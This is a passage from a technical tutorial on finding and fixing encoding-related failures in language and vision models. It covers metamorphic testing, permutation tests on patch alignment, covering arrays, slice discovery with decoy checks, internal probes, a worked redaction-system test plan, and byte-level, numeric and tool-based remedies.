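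### Step 2: Change one conversion and compare the answers

An invariance test changes the encoding, keeps the content the same and checks that the answer stays the same. Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing and write its rule as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are two inputs to the model f. If the inputs have the relation Rᵢ, such as being the same invoice at two sizes, the outputs should have the relation Rₒ, such as giving the same total. The tester does not need to know the correct total. This is a great advantage with language models, because the right output is often unknown or expensive to establish, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

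In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such rules from 44 papers. They tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, and the models broke the rules in 18% of about 560,000 tests. Among the changes most relevant to encoding, typing errors led to a violation in 21% of tests, errors typical of scanned text in 15%, extra spaces in 12% and changed capitalization in 10%.

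The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the question too much or too little. One misspelling, for example, turned a question about the capital of Chile into one about its "apitpul". In other cases, the program that compared the answers marked them as different when only their wording differed. Encoding tests can avoid many of these false alarms by asking for numbers or exact strings and by using changes that any reader would consider irrelevant.

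Invariance tests also miss wrong answers that stay the same when the input changes. In about 27% of the tests, the model passed by giving the same wrong answer to the original and altered inputs. A model that ignored its input would pass every invariance test. Testers should therefore include some changes that ought to alter the answer, such as replacing one digit of a phone number.

A model can also give different answers to the same input. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can happen even with random variation switched off, depending on the hardware or on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Running the unchanged input twice shows how much disagreement to expect from these causes alone.

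### Step 3: Sweep one quantity in small steps

A sweep gradually changes one quantity, such as the height of letters, the number of digits or the width of a shape, and measures accuracy at each step. A steady fall in accuracy as letters shrink suggests lost detail, while drops at regular intervals suggest that the input is moving in and out of alignment with fixed units. The steps must be small enough to catch such drops. With 14-pixel patches, testing only widths of 30, 50 and 80 pixels would miss them all.

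People easily see regular patterns in a noisy curve, so Hu and colleagues checked their patch-alignment drops with a permutation test. For each candidate interval T, they divided the accuracies into those measured at multiples of T and those measured at all other widths. They then calculated

t(T) = (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁),

where ȳ is the average accuracy in a group, s² its variance and n the number of widths in it. The subscript 0 marks the multiples of T. A strongly negative value means that accuracy is lower at the multiples than elsewhere, by more than the usual scatter would explain.

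To find out how often chance alone would produce such a value, they shuffled the accuracies among the widths and calculated t again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p(T) = (1 + number of shuffles with t at least as low) / (B + 1).

With 9,999 shuffles, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. For GPT-4.1-mini, the test gave these results for five of the candidate intervals:

| Interval in pixels | t | p |
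| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | −4.97 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | −1.57 | 0.01 |
| 19 | −0.40 | 0.24 |
| 24 | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

An interval of 8 also looks significant, because every multiple of 16 is a multiple of 8. For GPT-4o on a 448-pixel canvas, 14 and 21 tied for the lowest p-value, since every second multiple of 21 is a multiple of 14. Repeating the test on a 512-pixel canvas resolved the tie in favor of 14. The interval should scale with the canvas, so 14 should become 16 and 21 should become 24. The test found a clear drop at 16 and nothing unusual at 24 (p = 0.29).

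A prediction made in advance also protects against picking the best of many results. On the 544-pixel canvas, the p-value for the predicted interval of 17 was 0.01. If the researchers had tried 20 independent intervals and reported the best, chance would have produced a p-value that low about 18% of the time.

The full sweep used about 48,000 images for each configuration. Hu and colleagues found that about 8,000 were enough to show the pattern, at a cost of roughly $10 to $50.

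### Step 4: Test every item on a finite list

Some sets of inputs are small enough to test completely. Searches for glitch tokens, for example, test every token in a vocabulary. A tester could also try all 1,000 three-digit groups from 000 to 999, or all 784 possible positions of a picture relative to a grid of 28-pixel patches. However, a complete scan usually tests each input in only one or two contexts.

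Combinations of settings quickly become too numerous to test. Engineers therefore use a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that people have recently begun to test language models this way. *Imperative Interference* (2026), for example, studied a set of standing instructions with 22 removable blocks. Removing or keeping each block gives more than four million versions, but with a covering array, the researchers could test far fewer and still measure how pairs of blocks interact.

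The case for testing pairs of settings comes from ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, most software failures depend on one or two settings, and nearly all depend on six or fewer. NIST warns that testing pairs alone is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. It is uncertain how well this rule applies to neural networks, which do not follow explicit conditions such as "if the altitude is zero". *TestifAI* (2026), which tests combinations of changes to the inputs of neural networks, describes the rule as an assumption.

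### Step 5: Look for groups among the errors

The first four steps require someone to suspect a cause. Slice discovery instead starts from the model's errors and looks for groups of inputs that share a property and on which the model often fails.

One approach searches recorded properties of the inputs. SliceLine tries combinations such as "scanned" and "longer than 500 words" and lists those with the highest error rates. Another approach needs no recorded properties and groups inputs with similar embeddings. Spotlight looks for regions of the embedding space where errors are dense. Domino fits overlapping clusters of similar inputs that share correct labels and predictions, then finds words that describe each cluster. A third approach uses a language model to suggest explanations and then tests them, as *GH-ESD* (2025) does for programs that detect objects in pictures.

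*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) criticises explanations that come from a separate language model, because they may have little to do with how the tested model reached its answer. Its own method groups errors by the concepts that caused them. It applies to models that first predict understandable concepts, such as "dark skin", and base their final answer on those. Large language models do not normally work this way, so the method does not directly apply to them.

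A clustering method can only find a failure if its embeddings reflect the property that causes it. This is a serious problem for encoding failures, because an embedding may capture a document's topic but not how its numbers split into tokens. Liu and colleagues planted weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers and showed how much the results depend on the information recorded. The table gives the average share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the planted weakness. Where errors were not grouped, it gives the share of all errors that belonged to it.

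| Information used for grouping | Rare side views | Misleading link with medical devices | Wrong training labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Image and metadata | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| No grouping | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Metadata worked best for the rare side views because it recorded the angle of each X-ray. Token counts and letter heights after resizing could similarly help find encoding failures. But metadata did badly when the weakness came from wrong labels, and more than half of those runs produced no usable slice. All methods improved when the affected cases rose from 20% to 30% of the test images, which suggests small slices are hard to find.

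When a program returns many slices, someone must decide which to examine first. Konforti and colleagues rank them by how similar their members are and how consistently the model makes the same mistake, with a penalty for very small slices. The penalty filters out noise, but it could also push a rare encoding failure to the bottom of the list.

In active slice discovery, introduced in 2025, a person says whether an example belongs to the suspected slice, and the program uses the answer to choose the next example. Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments, using the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples the program was least certain about worked better than choosing at random. For the slice of comments that readers had marked with "disagree", 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to identify membership with 85.8% accuracy.

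That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If 15% of comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. Slices with typical vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, were easier to learn than reactions such as "sad". Encoding failures may be among the harder slices to learn, because documents with badly split numbers may share no words.

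### Checking patterns against decoys

The more groups a program searches, the more likely it is to find one with a high error rate by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduced a procedure called JANUS in June 2026 to filter out such false finds. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes a list of L yes-or-no properties, such as "the table is flattened into running text", without looking at the errors in the examples to be used.
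2. The tester divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. For each property, the program calculates the lift, which is the error rate among discovery examples with the property minus the error rate among those without it.
4. The program creates K decoys. For each one, it takes a real property and shuffles its yes and no labels among the examples. The decoy has as many yeses as the original but no real connection with the errors.
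5. The program looks for the lowest threshold τ at which it expects no more than 10% of the selected properties to be false. It estimates that share as (L / K) · D(τ) / R(τ), where D(τ) is the number of decoys and R(τ) the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in either direction.
6. The program recalculates the lift of the selected properties on the holdout set. It confirms a property if the lift has the same direction, is at least 10 percentage points and rests on enough examples.

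Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass a threshold of 25 points. The estimated false share is (10/200) × 8/6, or about 7%, so the threshold is acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to Claude Haiku 4.5 in three audits. In the first, which they designed, the model had to find a code by following links between tables. The other two used MuSiQue and LongBench v2, public benchmarks in which a model answers questions about supplied documents. The table also includes simulations that used the same sample sizes, and a comparison with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses.

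| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Wrong answers | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Properties confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false report if no pattern exists, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report if no pattern exists, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a real 15-point difference | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

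In the audit with linked tables, the error rate was 65% when the model had to follow a chain of three links and 7.5% when it had to follow only one. Five of the six confirmed properties involved these long chains, so they are not five separate weaknesses.

One of the confirmed combinations, long chains in flattened tables, is misleading about the effect of flattening. Flattened tables went with fewer errors on these difficult questions, with an error rate of 57.5%, compared with the 72.5% that the published figures imply for long chains in ordinary tables. Flattening looks harmful when the combination is compared with all other questions, which had an error rate of 29.2%. To learn the effect of a layout, a tester has to compare it with another layout on equally hard questions.

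On the public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with error rates up to 93%, but JANUS confirmed nothing. An earlier version of the LongBench audit shows why caution is reasonable. Twenty of the 34 properties had lifts of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one stood out from the decoys. That property's average lift fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

The decoys have no clear advantage. With the same holdout check, the Benjamini–Hochberg method at the 10% level confirmed the same six properties and made fewer false reports. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced JANUS's false reports on LongBench from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the Benjamini–Hochberg rate. The fixed list and the fresh examples are more useful than the decoys, and testers can combine them with any sound statistical method.

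Samples of this size also miss most real patterns. To have about an 80% chance of being confirmed, a difference had to reach 36 to 37 points in the first two audits and 46 to 47 in the third. The paper gives an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples needed to pass the final check,

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² · [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)],

where p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the slice, δ is their difference, c is the minimum lift, π is the slice's share of the examples, and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance. For a slice with 30% errors against 10% elsewhere, n is about 160 if the slice makes up a tenth of the examples and about 1,500 if it makes up a hundredth. Deliberately writing more examples of a suspected slice is therefore much cheaper than collecting more examples at random.

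### Step 6: Look for unused information inside the model

Once testers have found a failure, they need to know whether the information required for the right answer is still in the model. If it is, further training or a different prompt may help. If resizing has erased it, only a better input will help. With an open model, testers can train a probe to read the information from the model's internal numbers. Hou and colleagues, for example, used probes to try to recover a string's letter counts from each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

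*What do your logits know?* (2026) emphasises that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) adds that a probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples reveals little about what a model can do after three examples in a prompt. Testers should therefore check that the probe fails with shuffled labels, then alter the model's internal state and see whether its answer changes.

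A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small models to do arithmetic and placed probes at the equals sign. The probes found all three digits of the result there when the models wrote it as a single token, but only the first digit to be written when they wrote it digit by digit. A model can work out later digits as it goes along, so their absence at one point does not mean it cannot produce them. The information may also be present in a form the probe cannot read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which, for 5 of 72 task-model combinations, an internal signal changed the output even though three kinds of decoder had failed to read the answer.

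### A test plan for a redaction system

Suppose a company uses a model to find private numbers in customers' letters and an ordinary program to mask them. Any number the model misses stays visible. The testers write letters with invented numbers, so they know exactly what the system should mask.

They want to cover four ways of writing a number, three languages, three layouts and two channels (typed text and scans), which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Covering every pair of settings takes at least 12 tests, because the four number formats and three languages alone form 12 pairs. This set of 12 is enough:

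| Number format | English | Hindi | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits run together | sentence, typed | table, scanned | form, typed |
| Groups with spaces | table, scanned | form, typed | sentence, scanned |
| Groups with hyphens | form, scanned | sentence, typed | table, typed |
| Groups with full stops | sentence, scanned | form, scanned | table, typed |

These tests could reveal that the system misses numbers with full stops in scans, but they could not reveal a failure that occurs only with full stops in Hindi tables, because none of them combines those three settings. Covering every combination of three settings takes 36 tests.

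With 25 letters for each combination, the first round needs 300 letters. This round looks for suspicious settings. Even if the system had no weakness, testing all 72 combinations at the 5% significance level would produce 3.6 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97.5%.

Suppose that numbers with full stops look suspicious. The testers write 300 new letters, each in two versions that differ only in whether the number has hyphens or full stops. The system fails only on the full-stop version of 24 letters and only on the hyphen version of 6. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses just these two counts:

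(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8.

If the format made no difference, each of the 30 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.001. Letters on which both versions succeed or both fail don't show which format is worse.

Pairing the letters makes the test much more sensitive. If the system also failed on both versions of 20 letters, its failure rates would be 14.7% with full stops and 8.7% with hyphens. Treating these as results from two unrelated sets of letters would give a p-value of about 0.02. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in typical comparisons of two versions of a model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a method that accounts for both the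 pairing and the number of comparisons when more than two versions are tested on the same questions.

The p-value of 0.001 is convincing because the testers chose the comparison first and then used new letters. If it were the best of 72 independent results, chance would produce a p-value that low about 7% of the time.

According to a formula from Kübler and colleagues, a test on 300 pairs has about a 95% chance of detecting a true difference of six points at the 5% level if the two versions give different results on 10% of letters. The chance falls to about 50% for a difference of three points, and raising it back to 95% would take about 1,200 pairs.

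If the system makes no mistakes on 300 letters, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰), and it would leave 10,000 of every million private numbers visible. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Testers need about 3,000 trials to rule out a rate of 0.1%, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

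The limit applies to the whole mixture of letters and is much weaker for any part of it. If none of the 25 letters in one combination fail, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as about 11%. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent, so 300 copies of one letter with different numbers would provide less evidence than 300 different letters.

### What the search cannot find

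Testers can only confirm a pattern that a person or program has proposed. If nobody records that certain scans passed through a fax machine, no statistical method can identify the fax machine as the cause. Comparisons between encodings also miss failures that affect every version tested. If a system overlooks a new kind of identity number however people write it, it will give the same wrong answer for every version. A covering array may also miss failures that depend on an unusual combination of many settings.

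Closed models are harder to search. Without a list of the vocabulary, outsiders cannot scan every token unless an open model shares the tokenizer. Commercial services generally accept text rather than token numbers, so outsiders can't give a model the same text split in a different way. They also can't see the internal states that probes require. They can still compare the model's answers to different versions of an input, and count tokens if the provider offers a way to do so.

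Image systems are somewhat easier to examine from outside. Hu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels by resizing pictures themselves before sending them. If they chose the same size as the service, the answer should usually have stayed the same as for the original picture. Of 1,200 pictures, 320 kept the original answer only at 512 pixels and 109 only at 448 pixels, a difference far too large for chance. The method can fail if a service crops pictures according to their content or varies the resizing at random. An outsider could not then tell which pixels the model had received, or whether a wrong answer came from the resizing or from the model.

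## Changing the encoding, and what each change costs

The most thorough way to fix an encoding failure is to drop the tokenizer and give the model bytes. But English text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens, so a model that fully processes every byte needs far more computation. Most byte-level designs therefore group the bytes again inside the model.

### Grouping bytes inside the model

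Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model called BLT, which works as follows:

1. A small language model reads the text byte by byte and estimates how hard the next byte is to predict. Its measure is the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all 256 possible bytes v. Entropy is close to zero when one byte is almost certain and high when many are plausible.
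2. BLT starts a new group wherever the entropy passes a threshold or, in the largest version, jumps by a set amount. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is a group by itself. The rest of the name is easy to predict and forms a second group.
3. A small encoder combines the bytes of each group into one list of numbers. It uses an embedding for each byte and further embeddings for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end there.
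4. The large main network runs once per group, so predictable text takes little computation.
5. A small decoder turns the network's output back into bytes, with access to the encoder's information about individual bytes.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a model with Llama 3's tokenizer on the same amount of text, with equal computation.

| Test | Token model | BLT |
| --- | --- | --- |
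| Average of seven general tests | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Common-sense questions with altered spelling or capitals | 56.9% | 64.3% |
| CUTE (spelling and editing), average | 27.5% | 54.1% |
| Spell a word | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Substitute a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% |
| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Delete a word | 75.5% | 56.1% |

The CUTE average exaggerates BLT's advantage. The token model scored 0% when asked whether a word contained a given letter, although guessing would give 50%, so it probably didn't answer in the expected format. Its 1.1% spelling score is also doubtful, because a token model of similar size spelled 91.5% of words correctly in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025). The byte model in that comparison reached 97.3% but was slightly worse than the token model at inserting letters.

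BLT also translated better from languages with little training text. Its average score for translating 27 languages into English was 14.0 on a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations, compared with 12.1 for the token model. For Amharic the scores were 3.1 and 1.3, so both models' translations were nearly useless. Using bytes still leaves such languages at some disadvantage, because Amharic letters take more bytes than English ones.

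Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let the main model learn where to divide the text. Their H-Net compares its internal numbers for neighbouring bytes and tends to start a new group where they differ. The best version averaged 58.2% on seven general tests, against 55.5% for a 1.3-billion-parameter token model trained with the same data and computation. On questions with altered spelling or capitals, it scored 40.9%, against 32.3% for the token model. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) extends BLT with techniques for faster generation, and *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) compares several ways of grouping bytes, including fixed blocks, spaces and learned boundaries.

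Grouping can bring a new problem because the same text may be grouped differently in different contexts. Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT's groups grew longer in repetitive material such as multiple-choice questions, since repetition makes each byte easier to predict. They reduced the effect by resetting the small model at every line break. A long row of nearly identical items could still fall into a few large groups, which might hide the items much as tokens hide letters.

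### Why byte-level models still struggle with letters

Hou and colleagues state that even token-free models struggle with character-level tasks. They cite other work and did not test such models themselves. The claim is true of many models that group bytes, but plain byte models can do much better.

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token model Olmo 3 into a byte model, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The extra training text included a small amount of practice at letter tasks. For a fair comparison, they gave the original model the same extra training.

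| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with extra training | Bolmo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUTE | 56.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 55.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Programming | 39.5% | 37.8% | 40.7% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 66.1% | 65.5% |

Bolmo gained 21.7 points on CUTE, but 16 of those points came with the extra training and only about 6 with the change to bytes. Most of the loss in mathematics also came from the extra training. When each model served one request at a time, Bolmo generated about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3.

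Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found that grouping itself weakens letter skills. They trained small models of several designs, then gave them further training either on CUTE tasks alone or on ordinary text with 1% CUTE tasks mixed in. These are the results for their larger models, with about 400 million parameters in the plain byte version:

| Design | CUTE, letter tasks only | CUTE, mixed training | Generation speed |
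| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers alternating | 91.8% | 44.3% | 1.9 |
| Most like BLT and Bolmo | 92.0% | 17.8% | 1.9 |
| Tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.6 |

After mixed training, the design most like BLT did worse than the token model, although it received every letter. The cause seems to be attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions. A smaller model that processed words as units in ten of its twelve layers scored 0% even after training only on letter tasks. When the researchers applied attention to individual bytes in those ten layers, the score rose to 64%.

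Plain byte models can learn these tasks almost perfectly. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE, compared with 80.8% for the matching token model. Even the byte model with 200 million parameters scored 99.2%. That is far above the score of the 8-billion-parameter BLT and suggests that the training included practice at similar tasks. When the researchers combined the largest models with an image encoder, the byte version also read text in pictures better, scoring 42.4% on OCRBench against the token version's 34.7%.

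The byte models had the same number of parameters and saw about the same text, but they did more computation. With equal computation, the token models predicted text better, as measured by bits per byte. But *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure favours some tokenizers even when the models have learned nothing. Among trained models that differed in their tokenizers, its strongest correlation with a benchmark score was only −0.30. Results on tasks are therefore better evidence of what an encoding achieves.

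Results in Amharic also support the idea that access to small units helps. Edman and Fraser cite earlier work in which ordinary token models scored nearly 100% on letter tasks in Amharic. They suggest this is because tokenizers have hardly any merges for its script, so the models receive almost plain bytes. This splitting means Amharic text takes more tokens, but it may also make the letters easier for models to handle.

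Bytes alone will probably not fix counting, which Uzan and Pinter found to depend little on how the tokenizer split the word.

No leading model is known to have given up subword tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading models still used them, and billing in November 2026 suggests the same. A service that counted bytes would have charged only slightly more for Silfverström's Swedish translations than for the English originals, but the Swedish took about a third more tokens in the leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Minixhofer and colleagues think developers have stayed with tokens because new byte models start from scratch and can't keep up with constant improvements in how token models are trained. Converting a finished token model to bytes, as they did, avoids that problem.

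### Adding letters to a token model

A model can also keep its tokens and receive the letters separately. In the design by Cosma and colleagues, a small one-layer network reads the letters of each token and their positions within it. At every layer, the main model can use these letters to process each token, drawing on the token's own letters and those of earlier tokens. The model still writes whole tokens, so its answers don't get longer.

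The letter network added 1 million parameters to a 10-million-parameter model. Making it much narrower barely changed the results. When the researchers connected it at only one point, the middle of the model worked best. The ordinary model never learned the letter tasks with Wikipedia sentences, but the extended model made clear progress on them.

The letter network has to process a longer sequence than the main model, so its share of the computation grows in long documents. The experiments covered only small models and artificial editing tasks, with no general benchmarks. It is therefore unclear how much the letters would help a large model that has already learned to spell.

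### Splitting words at random during training

Developers can vary the tokens a model receives in training without changing the model's design. Hou and colleagues name two such methods, BPE-dropout and StochasTok. BPE-dropout randomly skips some merges. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "lowest" normally becomes "low" and "est", but if the tokenizer skips the merge of "lo" and "w", the model receives "lo", "w" and "est". StochasTok randomly splits some of the finished tokens into shorter ones, such as "est" into "es" and "t".

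Random splitting trains the model on different token sequences for the same word, which gives it evidence about spelling and should make unusual splits less harmful. It should also prevent some glitch tokens. The fragments "lo" and "es" never appear in the normally encoded toy corpus, but random splitting would give the model examples of both. It would not help with a username that is missing from the training text, so a later repair such as GlitchPatch is still useful there.

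Random splits make the training sequences longer, so the same computation covers less text. The model also sees each normal token less often. Too much splitting could therefore weaken performance on ordinary text in exchange for better handling of rare cases.

### Giving the model digits or values

Giving each digit its own token removes misaligned groups but makes inputs longer, and the model still has to work out each digit's place. Developers can help by adding an embedding for each digit's position within its number. Cosma and colleagues compare their letter positions to one such method, Abacus embeddings.

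A numeric embedding represents the value itself. In the simplest version, the model has one embedding for "a number" and multiplies it by the value, so 580 is larger than 570 however people write them. This would help the model compare sizes and handle different notations, but it can lose exact digits. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, stores whole numbers exactly up to 256 but rounds 257 to 256. An embedding scaled in this format would be the same for both numbers, so training could not teach the model to tell them apart. Higher precision or a logarithmic scale changes which numbers get confused but doesn't eliminate the confusion, so a model that has to copy an account number still needs the digits.

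A program must also decide which text counts as a number before the model sees it. If it converts 9.11 into a decimal value, the model should rank it below 9.9, which is correct for decimals but wrong for software versions. If it reads the European 4.359, meaning 4,359, as a little over four, the model never receives the original text and cannot use the context to correct the mistake. Keeping the original digits beside the value would avoid this but make the input longer.

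### Smaller patches and larger images

Halving the width of square image patches quadruples their number. A 448-pixel square image divides into 256 patches that are 28 pixels wide, or 1,024 patches that are 14 pixels wide. If attention compares every patch with every other, the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold, from about 65,500 to just over a million.

The total cost rises less than that, because much of the work applies to each patch separately. If attention accounts for a share s of the original computation, the new total is

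4 · (1 − s) + 16 · s

times the old one. With s at 10%, that is 5.2 times. Pagnoni and colleagues note that in large language models the per-position work dominates, so the increase is often closer to four than to sixteen.

Smaller patches spread a small object over more patches, which helps when the pixels are present but the model has too few patches to use them. They can't restore pixels lost in resizing, and edges can still fall on the borders between patches. With 28-pixel patches, a grid's lines all fall on these borders when its cells are 28, 56 or 84 pixels wide. With 14-pixel patches, this also happens when the cells are 14, 42 or 70 pixels wide.

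Keeping an image at its original size preserves small details but can require many more patches. An 8000-by-6000-pixel photo would need about 61,500 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, compared with 4,740 after the reduction that recent Claude models apply. That is 13 times as many patches and about 170 times as many comparisons between patches. Small text can also be harder to read in a large image, even when no pixels are lost.

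Zooming in on one region takes far fewer patches than tiling the whole picture, but somebody has to know where to look. If nobody does, a system can send an overview and tiles that cover everything, as Vohra and Xu did. With nine tiles, this can take about ten times as many patches as the overview alone. Tiles may also cut an object in two or show it twice where they overlap, so a model that counts cars could miss some or count others twice.

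### Tools and knowing when to use them

Tools work around the encoding without changing it. A model can spell a word out or use a calculator for sums, but a short program is better for counting letters because it receives the text itself. The model only has to copy "strawberry" into the program, which it can do without knowing how the word is spelt. This fails with a glitch token that the model cannot copy, because the program then gives an exact count for the wrong string.

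An image-cropping tool can bring back lost pixels only if it works on the original file.

All of this depends on the model using the tool when it needs to. If it does so in a share r of the cases it would otherwise get wrong, and the tool corrects a share s of those, the remaining share of errors is

1 − r · s.

A tool that corrects 90% of errors but is called in only half of the relevant cases leaves 55% of them in place.

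Direct measurements of r for encoding failures are scarce. The closest evidence is Vohra and Xu's test with large photographs, in which Claude and Gemini missed some details that they could read in tiles. In about half of those cases, they answered that they could not tell. This may be too optimistic for ordinary use, because every question offered that option, and a model that reports uncertainty may still not zoom in. A model that is confident in a misreading, as Gemini often was, has little reason to check it. ChatGPT's voice mode likewise did not pass the "seventeen" question to a stronger model.

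Developers can have ordinary software trigger the tool instead of the model. A program can detect a long sum and send it to a calculator, or cut every image above a certain size into tiles. This uses extra computation on inputs that didn't need it, and it helps only with failures that the developers already know about.
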